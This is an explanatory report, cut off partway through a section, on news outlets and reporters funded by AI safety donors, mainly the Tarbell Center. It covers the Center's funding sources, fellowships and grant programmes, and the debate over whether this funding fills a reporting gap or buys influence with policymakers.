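# News outlets funded by AI safety donors and their influence on policymakers

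## Which outlets AI safety donors fund, and how much they pay

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, charities, donors and campaigners who work to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, ranging from AI-enabled bioterrorism to systems that escape human control and human extinction. Since 2022, some of the movement's donors have also funded journalism, including a newsletter aimed at government and industry, reporters' salaries at large newspapers and broadcasters, grants for single stories, podcasts and online video. The largest known recipient, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in San Francisco, has received about $26 million. That is a large sum for a charity that trains and pays reporters on one beat, though far less than AI companies spend.

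Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that directs donations according to estimates of how much good they do. Many effective altruists concluded years ago that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is among the best uses of donations. The movement also funds malaria nets and farm-animal welfare, and many people who worry about AI have no connection with it. Its main opponents on AI are accelerationists, who favour rapid AI development with few legal restraints. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, described how the dispute between the two camps had spread from OpenAI's boardroom and the White House to who pays reporters.

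The dispute is heated because critics suspect that the coverage sways policymakers, meaning legislators, ministers, regulators, senior officials and their staff. Their suspicion combines three claims, that donors pay for an outlet, that its coverage favors their views, and that the coverage changed somebody's decision. Grant records can settle the first claim but are not evidence about the other two, so this report uses separate terms for an outlet's funding and its editorial line. It calls an outlet *safety-funded* if AI safety donors pay for part of it, whatever it publishes, and *safety-aligned* if its editorial line shares the movement's concerns, whoever pays. Several outlets are one but not the other.

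### The donors

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. It began as Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up to manage the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name in late 2025, after a series of critical press stories that, by Tani's account, had bothered it. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* emphasizes that Moskovitz signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the foundation also funds many other causes, including $450,000 for housing advocacy in Washington State, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. This makes some of its media grants hard to classify.

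Most of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risks, both makes and receives grants. The Washington Examiner reports that Open Philanthropy has funded it, so a grant from the institute is not necessarily independent of Moskovitz's fortune. Longview Philanthropy, based in London, advises wealthy donors on where to give. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a proposal for a public database of funding opportunities, names Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the field's established funders. Longview plays a large role in AI safety but does not appear in the public lists of Tarbell's donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in the AI company Anthropic, and critics of their giving regard those investments as a second motive.

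### How the money reaches an outlet

Tarbell's most direct route is to own an outlet. It founded and publishes *Transformer*, a newsletter on AI politics and policy. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center said it aimed to make *Transformer* the definitive source of news and analysis on transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to reshape society) for key decision-makers. The editor, Shakeel Hashim, is a former news editor at *The Economist* who came to Tarbell in 2024 on a paid residency for senior writers that became a permanent job. *Transformer* had a little over 6,000 subscribers in September 2025, and Tarbell wanted more than 40,000 and a staff of five. Because the newsletter is written for officials, it needs fewer readers than a local paper, for which 6,000 would be a poor circulation.

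In a newsroom placement, Tarbell pays the reporter, who works under the host newsroom's editors. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows spend three months from June on a full-time remote course about AI and reporting, meet for a week-long summit in August, and work in a newsroom from September to May, sometimes with an extension of another year. Applicants for the next round first take a work test, then interview with Tarbell, and then interview with newsrooms. Tarbell therefore in effect decides which applicants an editor meets, and the editor has a say in who joins the newsroom. Fellows are now paid $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and city, and senior fellows are paid $115,000 to $135,000.

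By the end of 2025, Tani found, *Time* had taken four fellows and *The Verge* a series of them, whom it treated much like junior staff. Bloomberg, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Information* had also hosted fellows. Semafor, Tani's employer, took one earlier in 2025 but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tarbell also paid Kai Williams to write for the newsletter *Understanding AI* until the newsletter hired him, with no break in his work there. According to the newsletter's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, reader subscriptions then began to cover his salary.

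Donors and intermediaries also fund individual reporting projects. Tarbell's story grants cover the costs of a piece, including the reporter's time, for freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world. In June 2026 the grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, and Tarbell wanted stories on frontier AI companies, policy and politics, AI in government and the military, jobs, and China, as well as explainers (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). Earlier grants supported two projects on subjects not specific to the AI safety movement: an investigation into the defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico, and a series in *MIT Technology Review* on AI's energy demand.

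Some grants support a whole publication. In 2023 and 2024, Joel Becker and Evan Hubinger, two individual grantmakers at the funding platform Manifund, gave $38,000 to *ChinaTalk*, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast on China and technology. *ChinaTalk* was then a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year. The grants were the first outside money Schneider had taken, and they let him cut back on consulting. *Regranting in 2026* reports that *ChinaTalk* now has five full-time staff and has since received money from Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic and Emergent Ventures. Emergent Ventures is the economist Tyler Cowen's grant programme and has no AI safety mission. A small early grant may well have mattered more to the survival of a one-man newsletter than a far larger one would to a broadcaster.

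AI safety organisations also publish newsletters. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, and the Future of Life Institute has a newsletter and a long-running podcast. Coefficient Giving has been a major funder of the Center, whose sister lobbying group co-sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Legislative aides can easily see that an interested party wrote the Center's newsletter, but they have to look for the disclosure in a wire story by a reporter whose salary Tarbell funds.

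Video is the newest of these forms and the least documented. Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that explains AI risk through cartoons, has received grants from Open Philanthropy. The channel *AI in Context* publishes documentary-style films and is run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose largest funder has long been Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute runs a Digital Media Accelerator that pays independent creators who make material about AI. These payments to creators are the hardest to trace, because they may go to one person for one series and never appear as a grant to a media organisation.

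### How Tarbell grew

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022, after a spell at Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new non-profits. Its first fellowships ran under Training for Good, a charity he had helped to found. The fellowship had 7 fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Tarbell had planned on 20 for the cohort due in newsrooms in September 2026, five of them reporters with more than five years' experience. Its partners, in seven cities from Hong Kong to Washington, now include NPR, CBS News, CNBC, *USA Today*, *Fortune*, TechCrunch and *Science*.

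Pay also rose. The Tarbell Center offered a stipend of up to $50,000 in 2024 and up to $70,000 a year later, and its lowest salary is now above $70,000. At current pay, a cohort of 15 ordinary and 5 senior fellows would cost between $1.7 million and $2.5 million a year in salaries alone. In 2024 Tarbell hoped to support 1,000 stories at major outlets by 2029. By September 2025 it had raised the target to 10,000 by 2030. The second figure comes from a fundraising appeal, and charities inflate their targets when they raise money, so it is best taken as a sign of ambition.

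At that point, the plan for grants to institutions, rather than to individual reporters, was a $500,000 pilot in 2026. On October 4, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) broke the news that Tarbell would put about twenty times that amount into newsrooms and reporting projects by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026), published the next day, lists the first grants: $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a free, twice-weekly video show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, former hosts of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*. NPR is a partner in the show, but Roush names the show itself as the grantee, so the $480,000 should not be counted as a grant to NPR.

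*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that most new grants will run from $50,000 to $500,000, with several million dollars possible for selected projects. A grant of $500,000 can pay for a whole desk rather than the single article Tarbell could fund before, and the desk's staff would want it to continue the following year. Tarbell's rules leave editorial decisions to the recipients. The fund's priorities include accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union, incidents, China, the labour market and AI's transformative potential. Newsrooms can apply until December 11, 2026.

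### Who pays Tarbell

The fullest account of Tarbell's income is an entry in Trace, a database of AI safety grants that Manifund hosts. The entry, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists 17 grants from 11 funders between 2022 and September 2026, totaling $25,993,457.

| Donor | Number of grants | Amount (millions of dollars) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | 23.10 | 89% |
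| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | 2.11 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | 0.59 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | 0.15 | 1% |
| Seven small donors | 7 | 0.04 | under 1% |

Tallinn most recently gave $807,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September 2026. The EA Infrastructure Fund pools donations for projects that build up the effective altruism movement. Trace covers about $2.8 billion of funding going back to 2003, and Tarbell accounts for a little under 1 percent of it.

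Trace compiles its total from public sources, with estimates where nobody has published a figure, and the donors' own records confirm only parts of it. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced its first grant to the Tarbell fellowship as $575,000 paid to Training for Good. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the updated announcement, it raised the amount to $999,000 in February 2025. Part of that was for Training for Good's general running costs, so not all of the grant went to Tarbell. The donor listed the grant under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, which gives some indication of why it gave but is not evidence of what the fellows wrote. If this is one of the five grants in Trace, it accounts for less than $1 million of Coefficient Giving's $23.1 million. The other $22 million or so is best attributed to Manifund until each grant can be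 matched to the donor's own announcements.

Trace also contains small errors in both directions. Six of the seven small gifts came through Tarbell's fundraiser on Manifund and total $28,650. Tarbell returned exactly that sum in September 2026 to protest Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, a former executive linked to the collapsed crypto exchange FTX, but Trace still counts the money as income. Trace also omits seven donors that Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists without amounts, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, the Casey & Family Foundation and ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. These errors are unlikely to change the overall picture, in which one foundation supplies nearly nine dollars in ten.

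Press reports make Tarbell look like a much smaller organisation, probably mainly because of their timing. The best-known articles date from late 2025, when Tarbell was still asking for $6.4 million to pay for its growth in 2026, which would make little sense if it already had most of the $23.1 million. Reporters also had to rely on Tarbell's own disclosures, which gave bands instead of amounts. The Washington Examiner could put the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each at between $100,000 and $1 million, and it named Open Philanthropy as the largest donor without giving a figure. The institute's $150,000 in Trace fits its band. Tallinn's gifts before September 2026 total $1,303,000, which exceeds the fund's band, so the band may have predated one of them or covered only a single grant. Anyone who searched the foundation's records for "Tarbell" as a recipient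 would also have missed the first grant, which was listed under another charity's name.

The figure most likely to mislead comes from Abu-Fadel's October 2026 article, which an AI system drafted from Semafor's report before she edited it. She writes that Tarbell had committed about $400,000 over the previous four years. That is money going out, whereas Trace counts money coming in. The $400,000 cannot be all of Tarbell's spending, because sixteen fellows at even $50,000 each would have cost $800,000 in a single year. It must refer to story grants, but it looks low even for those, since Tarbell planned to give away $350,000 in story grants in 2025 alone.

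### Counting the same dollar twice

Most of this money passes through at least one intermediary before it reaches a reporter. This practice, known as regranting, makes it easy to overstate total funding. Suppose the $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team came from a larger grant that Coefficient Giving made to Tarbell. If one record lists the full grant to Tarbell and another lists Tarbell's $250,000 grant to NPR, adding them together counts the $250,000 twice.

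The error becomes serious with larger sums. Adding the $26 million Tarbell has received to the $10 million it has pledged, and reporting that AI safety donors have put $36 million into AI journalism through Tarbell, would probably count the same money twice. The $10 million will presumably come out of the money Tarbell has received, or out of gifts that a later edition of the database will record as income. A total should count each dollar once, either when it leaves the original donor, to measure how much donors spend, or when it reaches a newsroom, to measure how much newsrooms depend on donors. The two totals will differ even when both are correct, because the intermediary keeps some of the money for its staff and courses.

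Regranting can also cause a donation to be credited to the wrong person. Trace lists Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an AI safety research group, as the funder of one of the returned $10,000 donations. Hobbhahn wrote on Manifund that he was recommending the donation as a regrantor, which means he was choosing how to allocate other people's money. Tarbell's list of funders does not include whoever provided that money.

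### Hard cases

Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, has supported reporters in residence who cover technology, an arrangement that closely resembles a Tarbell residency. But it has focused mainly on corporate power and the harms technology does to people now, and the AI safety movement does not usually count it as one of its own. A definition of safety-funded media based on who pays therefore excludes its reporters, even when they write the same critical stories about the same companies as safety-funded reporters. A measure of all philanthropic money behind critical coverage of AI would include their funding.

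*The Argument*, a centre-left magazine, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. The Washington Examiner covered it in the same story as Tarbell and pointed to three articles the magazine later published, which were a case for making it possible to sue AI companies, a piece on ChatGPT and the end of learning, and a favourable review of a book that argues AI companies are risking the destruction of the human race. The magazine is safety-funded under the definition because an AI safety donor paid for part of it, but the $1 million should not be counted as spending on AI coverage because the donor gave it for something else. The grant may have made the editors friendlier to their funder's other causes, but it is at least as likely that a magazine started in 2025 by people interested in policy would have written about AI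 anyway.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former Bloomberg reporter, has for years written *Import AI*, a widely read weekly newsletter on AI research. No AI safety donor is known to fund it, so it doesn't belong on a list of safety-funded outlets. But it covers some of the same concerns as the AI safety movement, and Clark has a far more direct financial interest in AI policy than any Tarbell fellow. A reader who used such a list to identify conflicts of interest would therefore miss one of the clearest.

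Some writers who share the AI safety movement's worries earn an ordinary salary from their outlet. Ezra Klein, for example, has written columns and conducted long interviews about the dangers of advanced AI for the *New York Times*, which pays him. His work, like that of many reporters on technology desks that no foundation supports, shows that outlets can publish alarming articles about AI without a grant.

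Donors may fund only a small part of an outlet. After October 2026, it is accurate to call NPR's Power and Influence team safety-funded, but it would be misleading to call NPR itself safety-funded, because the $250,000 pays for one team in a national network with hundreds of journalists, most of whom have never written about AI. It makes sense to apply the label to the smallest unit the money pays for: the post in a placement, the team or show in a programme grant, and the whole publication only where the funded body owns it, as with *Transformer*.

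## The view that donors' money fills a gap in reporting

Supporters of this funding argue that newsrooms cannot afford the AI reporting the public needs, so donors are paying for work that would otherwise not exist. Tarbell made this argument in its 2025 appeal on Manifund. Most outlets have no reliable income, so they neglect expensive projects such as investigations into AI companies or their lobbyists. Editors with fewer staff follow the day's news. Even a technology desk that covers AI closely will put model releases and funding deals ahead of slower developments, such as research findings or policy changes in China. Tarbell warned that without better reporting, companies could quietly break their voluntary safety commitments, and officials could miss early signs of danger.

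### The shortage of reporters

The news industry's finances are poor. According to Boston 25 News' *Press Forward completes nearly $600M in journalism investments about 2 years early*, Northwestern University counted 238 American counties with no local professional source of news, 12% more than a year before. Non-profit newsrooms have grown, but Poynter's *Nonprofit news* describes a report that found they generate a fraction of what newspapers once did and that most rely on philanthropy for much of their funding.

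Most of Tarbell's hosts are national or international outlets, though, and the loss of a county's weekly paper is weak evidence that Bloomberg cannot afford an AI reporter. The argument that donors fill a gap fits some hosts better than others. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started. The Washington Examiner presented this as an example of the advantage that donors' money buys, but a supporter could cite the same dates as evidence that NBC had no money for the post, and both could be right.

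Congress took back $1.1 billion in funding for public media in the summer of 2025. New England Public Media's *NPR receives $113 million in charitable gifts* (2026) reports that NPR announced two gifts totaling that amount the following April. The donors gave the money for digital technology and for tools that local stations can share, so NPR could still be short of money for a reporting team, even though the gifts are far larger than Tarbell's $250,000.

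The Tarbell Center has estimated on a fundraising page that there are only a few dozen full-time AI reporters, a figure that is hard to check. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and shares many of the movement's fears, was unsure whether AI reporting needed more investment. In a November 2025 review that Manifund reproduces in Trace, he wrote that there was more technology reporting every day and that he never had trouble finding material. He was still happy for Tarbell to get more money, because he thought journalism in general needed to be better. There is probably now plenty of AI news but too little investigation, which would make both Tarbell and Mowshowitz right.

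In its appeal, Tarbell also described a second gap, in journalists' understanding of AI. Many journalists doubt that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or threaten society, and Tarbell thought this was largely because they hadn't studied the evidence. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team with a deep understanding of large-scale risks, and to cover AI with at least as much urgency as climate change. An accelerationist could agree that newsrooms need more staff but dispute that better-informed reporters would be more worried. On Tarbell's account, a newsroom with plenty of AI reporters would still have a gap if they all dismissed the fear of extinction. Supporters can reply that training gives reporters the evidence and lets them draw their own conclusions. The comparison with climate change is weak, because experts disagree far more about the dangers of AI than about whether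 the planet is warming.

### How a placement works

The Tarbell Center is taking applications from journalists and subject-matter experts until November 22, 2026, for placements that begin in September 2027. Selection takes about six months. Tarbell screens applicants until February, newsrooms interview them in February and March, and the final choices come in late March. Most applicants need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Hong Kong, because Tarbell rarely sponsors visas.

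The summer training includes guest lectures and graded assignments. Tarbell has hired people with newsroom experience to run its programmes. Its partnerships director in 2025, Leah Harrison, had spent more than two decades at Bloomberg and had worked as a newsroom trainer.

Once the placement starts, the host's editors assign and edit the fellow's stories. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns *The Verge*, told Tani the same thing, though none would speak on the record. Even the Washington Examiner accepts that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as the host's other stories. Hosts also seem free to publish nothing by their fellow, as Semafor did. After nine months the host can hire the fellow or let them go, and in some cases Tarbell pays for another year, so a newsroom can have a reporter for 21 months without paying a salary.

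### The two firewalls

A firewall is a rule that keeps donors, or an intermediary, out of editorial decisions. According to Abu-Fadel, Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it funds. Having written rules puts Tarbell ahead of many newsrooms. The Columbia Journalism Review cites a survey in which only about half of 293 non-profit news organisations had written guidelines on what money they would accept.

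Tarbell's policy allows it to select people and projects by subject but not by opinion. Crosson told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." Roush reported that the $10 million fund comes with a similar promise and a list of priority subjects. On Idealist, a website for non-profit jobs, Tarbell says that some of its programmes have "priority focus areas", and that within those it chooses people and projects on "merit and understanding, not ideological alignment."

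Donors can also choose which subjects to fund. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes the institute's $150,000 grant, which was for story grants on "current & future harms from AI" and included lobbying over AI policy among the suggested topics. The wording closely follows Tarbell's own description of the programme, so the institute probably took the list from Tarbell's proposal rather than imposing one. Even so, neither firewall prevents a donor who never asks to see a story from paying for reporting on harms.

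*Transformer* has only the first firewall, because it has no separate host newsroom. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* states that the publication keeps its editorial independence from its funders, mainly Coefficient Giving. It also sets out some core views and invites debate beyond them. A funder who is happy with those core views has little reason to interfere.

Tarbell also names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks host newsrooms to disclose its support. Neither Civic Tech Guide nor Trace lists a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most advanced AI systems, among Tarbell's donors, which is consistent with a ban on money from such companies. Refusing that money spares reporters the most obvious conflict of interest, but it does not exclude donors who have invested in a laboratory, as Moskovitz and Tallinn did in Anthropic.

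Most of the people who vouch for the firewalls have a stake in them. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of *Time*, told Tani that the foundation has no involvement in coverage decisions. Kevin Roose said Tarbell had not interfered when Casey Newton worked with it through his newsletter *Platformer*, but Roose and Newton's new show had just received $480,000 from Tarbell. Critics have had every reason to look for a breach, but neither the *Washington Examiner* nor Tani reported one. Giving editors orders would also be risky for Tarbell, since any editor who received one could publish it.

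### Evidence that the reporting is good

Tani was wary of the arrangement, but he credited fellows with "legitimately newsworthy scoops" and wrote that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic is the most useful evidence here because the donors had invested in the company, yet the coverage of it was not always favorable. When a fellow at NBC reported on OpenAI's legal threats against its critics, OpenAI objected to who had paid the reporter but did not dispute the story.

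The *Washington Examiner*, in a hostile review, also found a handful of stories about useful applications of AI. In October 2025 the fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese technology firm had made its research more efficient with AI. A few days later the same fellow covered a study on whether flattering chatbots harm mental health. That mix seems normal for a technology reporter. The favourable stories show that fellows can publish such work, but not that the coverage as a whole is balanced.

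Hiring a fellow is stronger evidence of the fellow's value than praise, because it costs the host money. Timothy B. Lee, who edits Understanding AI, hired his fellow, Kai Williams. Tarbell reported in 2025 that 42% of its full-time alumni had gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had stayed with their hosts on Tarbell's money, or had left journalism. Without a comparison group of similar young reporters, it is hard to know whether 42% is good. It is also unclear whether the hosts that did not hire their fellows lacked the money or did not want them.

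The most detailed praise comes from the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote on Manifund that Tarbell's journalists were often less experienced than their colleagues but had read the paper, prepared their questions and pressed him on the limits of his work. He said their articles had far fewer factual errors than he was used to. He added that in calling their work "better", he did not mean that it represented his opinion.

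Hobbhahn is well placed to spot mistakes about his own research, but he wrote this while recommending the $10,000 donation to Tarbell. He was also describing his own experience, which is less reliable than checking a sample of articles for errors. Critics worry about more than accuracy, since a reporter can get every fact right in a story that an editor without donors' money would never have assigned. Marcus Abramovitch, another of Tarbell's backers, had also heard good things about the reporters, but he worried that Tarbell was growing too quickly and had not been very cost-effective. He admitted that he had not done many calculations.

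### Who chooses the reporters and subjects

An editorial firewall can protect a story from donors' influence once an editor has assigned it. By then, Tarbell has chosen which reporters to train, and its donors have decided that AI needs more reporters than a subject such as housing does.

Tarbell's recruitment notices suggest that applicants' opinions once played some part in its choice of fellows. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the Tarbell Center described its ideal applicants for the 2025 fellowship as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence." It added that people interested in reducing those risks neglected journalism as a career. This is hard to reconcile with a policy of ignoring ideological alignment. The 16 fellows whose articles the Washington Examiner reviewed came from the 2025 round.

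The language has since become more neutral. Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* described ideal applicants as "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", while the current notice invites people interested in covering AI. Tarbell may have changed how it selects fellows, or only how it advertises. The 2026 notice also gave the chance to "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" as a reason to go into journalism, though most editors would not consider that part of the job. Editors can reject candidates they think are campaigners, which is probably a better safeguard than the wording of a notice.

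Outside journalists help award the story grants. Creative Writing News, a website for writers, lists five members of the judging panel, including Sharon Weinberger of the *Wall Street Journal* and Scott Rosenberg, formerly of Axios. The other three have ties to Tarbell. Newton and Lee run newsletters that have hosted fellows, and Shakeel Hashim edits *Transformer*.

Supporters reply that every funder of journalism chooses subjects, and there are many examples of this. Mother Jones' *Editorial Standards and Practices* allows the newsroom to accept donations for broad topics as long as it keeps full control of the coverage. The Allbritton Journalism Institute, which publishes the Washington news site NOTUS, follows a similar standard from the Institute for Nonprofit News. In Chicago, 12 donors put nearly $1 million into a fund for reporting on immigration, which went to 12 news organisations,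 including ProPublica. ProPublica's *Gift Acceptance Practices*, one of the stricter policies, bars donors from dictating what it reports on. ProPublica presumably saw no conflict in taking money for a subject it wanted to cover anyway.

Tarbell's placements resemble those of the Fund for American Studies, an educational non-profit that was due to place one fellow each at the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* in 2026, according to O'Dwyer's *Media Maneuvers* (2026). The fund wants writers who will challenge "prevailing orthodoxies when warranted." But its programme is meant to strengthen opinion journalism, where readers expect a point of view, whereas Tarbell's fellows work as reporters.

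These examples show that Tarbell's kind of funding has precedents, but they do not show whether it distorts coverage. Tarbell also differs from the Chicago fund in two important ways. One foundation supplies 89% of Tarbell's money, and Tarbell screens the reporters in its fellowship before newsrooms meet them. Under the new grants to institutions, newsrooms do their own hiring. NPR could use its $250,000 to pay a reporter who thinks the fear of AI is overblown, but that reporter would still have to cover AI.

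## The view that donors are buying influence

Critics see the same arrangement as a way to buy influence. They say that donors who want tighter rules for AI companies pay reporters to cover those companies, that the stories appear under the names of trusted newspapers and broadcasters, and that readers, some of them in government, don't know who paid. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on Tarbell in a right-leaning newsletter, calls it an "influence operation." The accelerationists in Tani's article make a milder criticism, that newsrooms are taking free labour and letting it tilt their coverage towards one ideology.

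The firewalls do not settle this dispute, because these critics do not claim that anyone gives the reporters orders. Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that has published the fullest case against Tarbell, accepts that, in a narrow sense, Tarbell never dictates what its journalists write. It objects that Tarbell chooses the reporters, and that its donors have a political aim and a financial interest in the results.

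### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In the best-known incident, OpenAI served two subpoenas (orders to hand over evidence) in August 2025, one on Encode, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin said that a sheriff brought his to his home. He said OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53, California's AI transparency law, with state lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had supported the law and criticised OpenAI's restructuring. Calvin believed OpenAI was using its court fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding for that case.

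In October, NBC News then reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against several non-profits that had criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the connection, and NBC added a note to the story. According to the Washington Examiner, the note says that Tarbell pays the fellow's salary and that the institute funds Tarbell.

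OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint. Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said it was "telling" that the company was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing the findings. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI should have been examining its own conduct rather than looking for a conspiracy.

OpenAI was right about the omission. The story mentioned the institute as a target of OpenAI's lawyers, and it should have disclosed that the institute also gave money to Tarbell, the charity paying the reporter. But the institute's $150,000 was a very small share of Tarbell's funding. Manifund's total for Tarbell includes $16.81 million from Coefficient Giving in February 2026 and $807,000 from Jaan Tallinn that September, both after the story. Without those grants and the small gifts that the database dates to June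 2026, Tarbell had received about $8.35 million, of which the institute gave 1.8 percent. Some of that $8.35 million may also have come after October 2025, because Amuse on X gives only a combined figure of $5.3 million for Coefficient Giving's grants in 2024 and 2025. Even if all $5.3 million arrived after the story, the institute's share would have been under 5 percent.

The Future of Life Institute also earmarked its money for story grants, so none of it should have gone towards the salary of a reporter on the fellowship. A gift for one programme can still free up a charity's other money for another, though. The institute's gift could have covered more than 40 percent of the $350,000 in story grants that Tarbell planned to give out in 2025, so OpenAI's complaint would have been much stronger if a story grant had paid for the article.

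Coefficient Giving was the more important connection. It had supplied about three-quarters of Tarbell's money by the end of 2025 and, according to the Washington Examiner, had funded the institute too. Nothing in Tani's account suggests that OpenAI raised this connection.

### What Tarbell and its donors want from the coverage

The critics' best evidence of a political aim comes from the AI safety movement's own writing. Manifund lists Tarbell under both "AI governance, policy, and advocacy" and building up the AI safety field, and labels several of the small gifts "Advocacy". Nick Saraev, who gave $1,000, commented on Manifund that public validation of ideas such as misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, could make people concerned about risks they still think of as science fiction. He considered this good value by its cost per impression, a measure advertisers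 use. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, whose review is mostly friendly, writes that Tarbell sponsors "article placement", a public relations term, though he probably meant the story grants.

Tarbell was more careful in its 2025 appeal, but it still promised donors an effect on people in power. It said expert reporters could recognise early AI incidents and communicate them to decision-makers with appropriate urgency. It also proposed investigations into lobbying, and its two examples were the industry's influence on SB 1047 and the pro-AI political fund Leading the Future. AI safety groups had also lobbied over SB 1047, and one had co-sponsored it, so an accelerationist could fairly ask whether Tarbell would pay for an investigation of those groups.

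All this is good evidence of what some donors hoped for, but much weaker evidence of what editors published, since a charity asking for money naturally describes its work in terms its donors like. And Manifund, not Tarbell, chose the "advocacy" label.

The newsletter Amuse on X describes Tarbell's grantmaking as "a lobbying operation with bylines." According to the newsletter, Tarbell's published grant criteria give preference to stories seen "by people with decision-making power" and count "catalyzing policy change" as a measure of success.

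Tarbell prefers established, influential outlets that can reach decision-makers and large audiences, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. The site summarises the criteria for the round that closed in March 2026 as the story's potential impact, its reach and audience, the applicant's experience and the project's feasibility. Otoibhi, writing for Nigeria's International Centre for Investigative Reporting, described a similar preference for influential publications in the round that closed in July.

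Neither summary mentions policy change. Amuse on X quotes the phrase without the sentence around it, so it is unclear whether policy change is one example of impact in a list or the main purpose of the grants. Lobbying also means pressing officials for a particular decision, whereas a criterion that rewards any policy change would reward a story that led a state to repeal an AI law.

Other funders and newsrooms want results too. ProPublica's stated mission is to spur reform, but few people would call it a lobbying firm. The Pulitzer Center, which supports international reporting, offers grants for reporting on AI. According to the notice reproduced in *AI Reporting Grants*, it wants nuanced stories about how AI systems are designed, sold and deployed, and values reporting that centres on the people those systems affect. These criteria also steer reporters, probably towards stories of harm.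 Tarbell's wording sounds more like a campaign because it stresses the people who will read a story, while the Pulitzer Center's stresses the people in it.

Dossier objects to how Tarbell picks the winners. A panel of judges scores the applications, and Tarbell's staff make the final choice where the judges disagree. But this arrangement is fairly ordinary. Northwestern University's Medill journalism school describes a similar one in the Data-Driven Reporting Project's *Thirteen more investigative projects to receive financial and technical support*, for a fund that Google and Arnold Ventures have supported. Ten reviewers score each application on six criteria, and Medill makes every decision on their advice, so on paper its staff have more power over the awards than Tarbell's do. Neither Google nor Arnold Ventures helped choose the reviewers or the projects.

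A better objection applies to one of the judges, Casey Newton, whose show received $480,000 from Tarbell. That money came from a separate programme, and there is no sign that Newton had a say in his own grant. Still, a judge whose show depends on Tarbell for that much money has a reason to choose stories he thinks Tarbell would like.

The Amuse on X article reports that its writer applied for a story grant, encouraged other journalists to apply, and was rejected, as was every journalist the writer knew who was favourable or neutral towards AI or data centres. The article treats this as proof that Tarbell screens applicants by opinion, but it does not say how many people applied or how many applications normally succeed. If Tarbell funded one application in ten, and the writer and four friends applied, there would be a 59 percent chance of all five being rejected even if the judges ignored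 their opinions. A list of all the proposals, with names removed, would be a much better test.

### The donors' stakes in Anthropic

Some critics think the donors also stand to make money. Dossier calls Dustin Moskovitz a major shareholder in Anthropic and says the company wants a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that a large laboratory can afford to follow and a new competitor cannot. Amuse on X argues that bad press for Nvidia might help Anthropic. Anthropic has lobbied the Trump administration to tighten controls on exports of AI chips to China, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, has been the loudest opponent of tighter controls. The newsletter's main example of such press is the fellows' coverage of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026.

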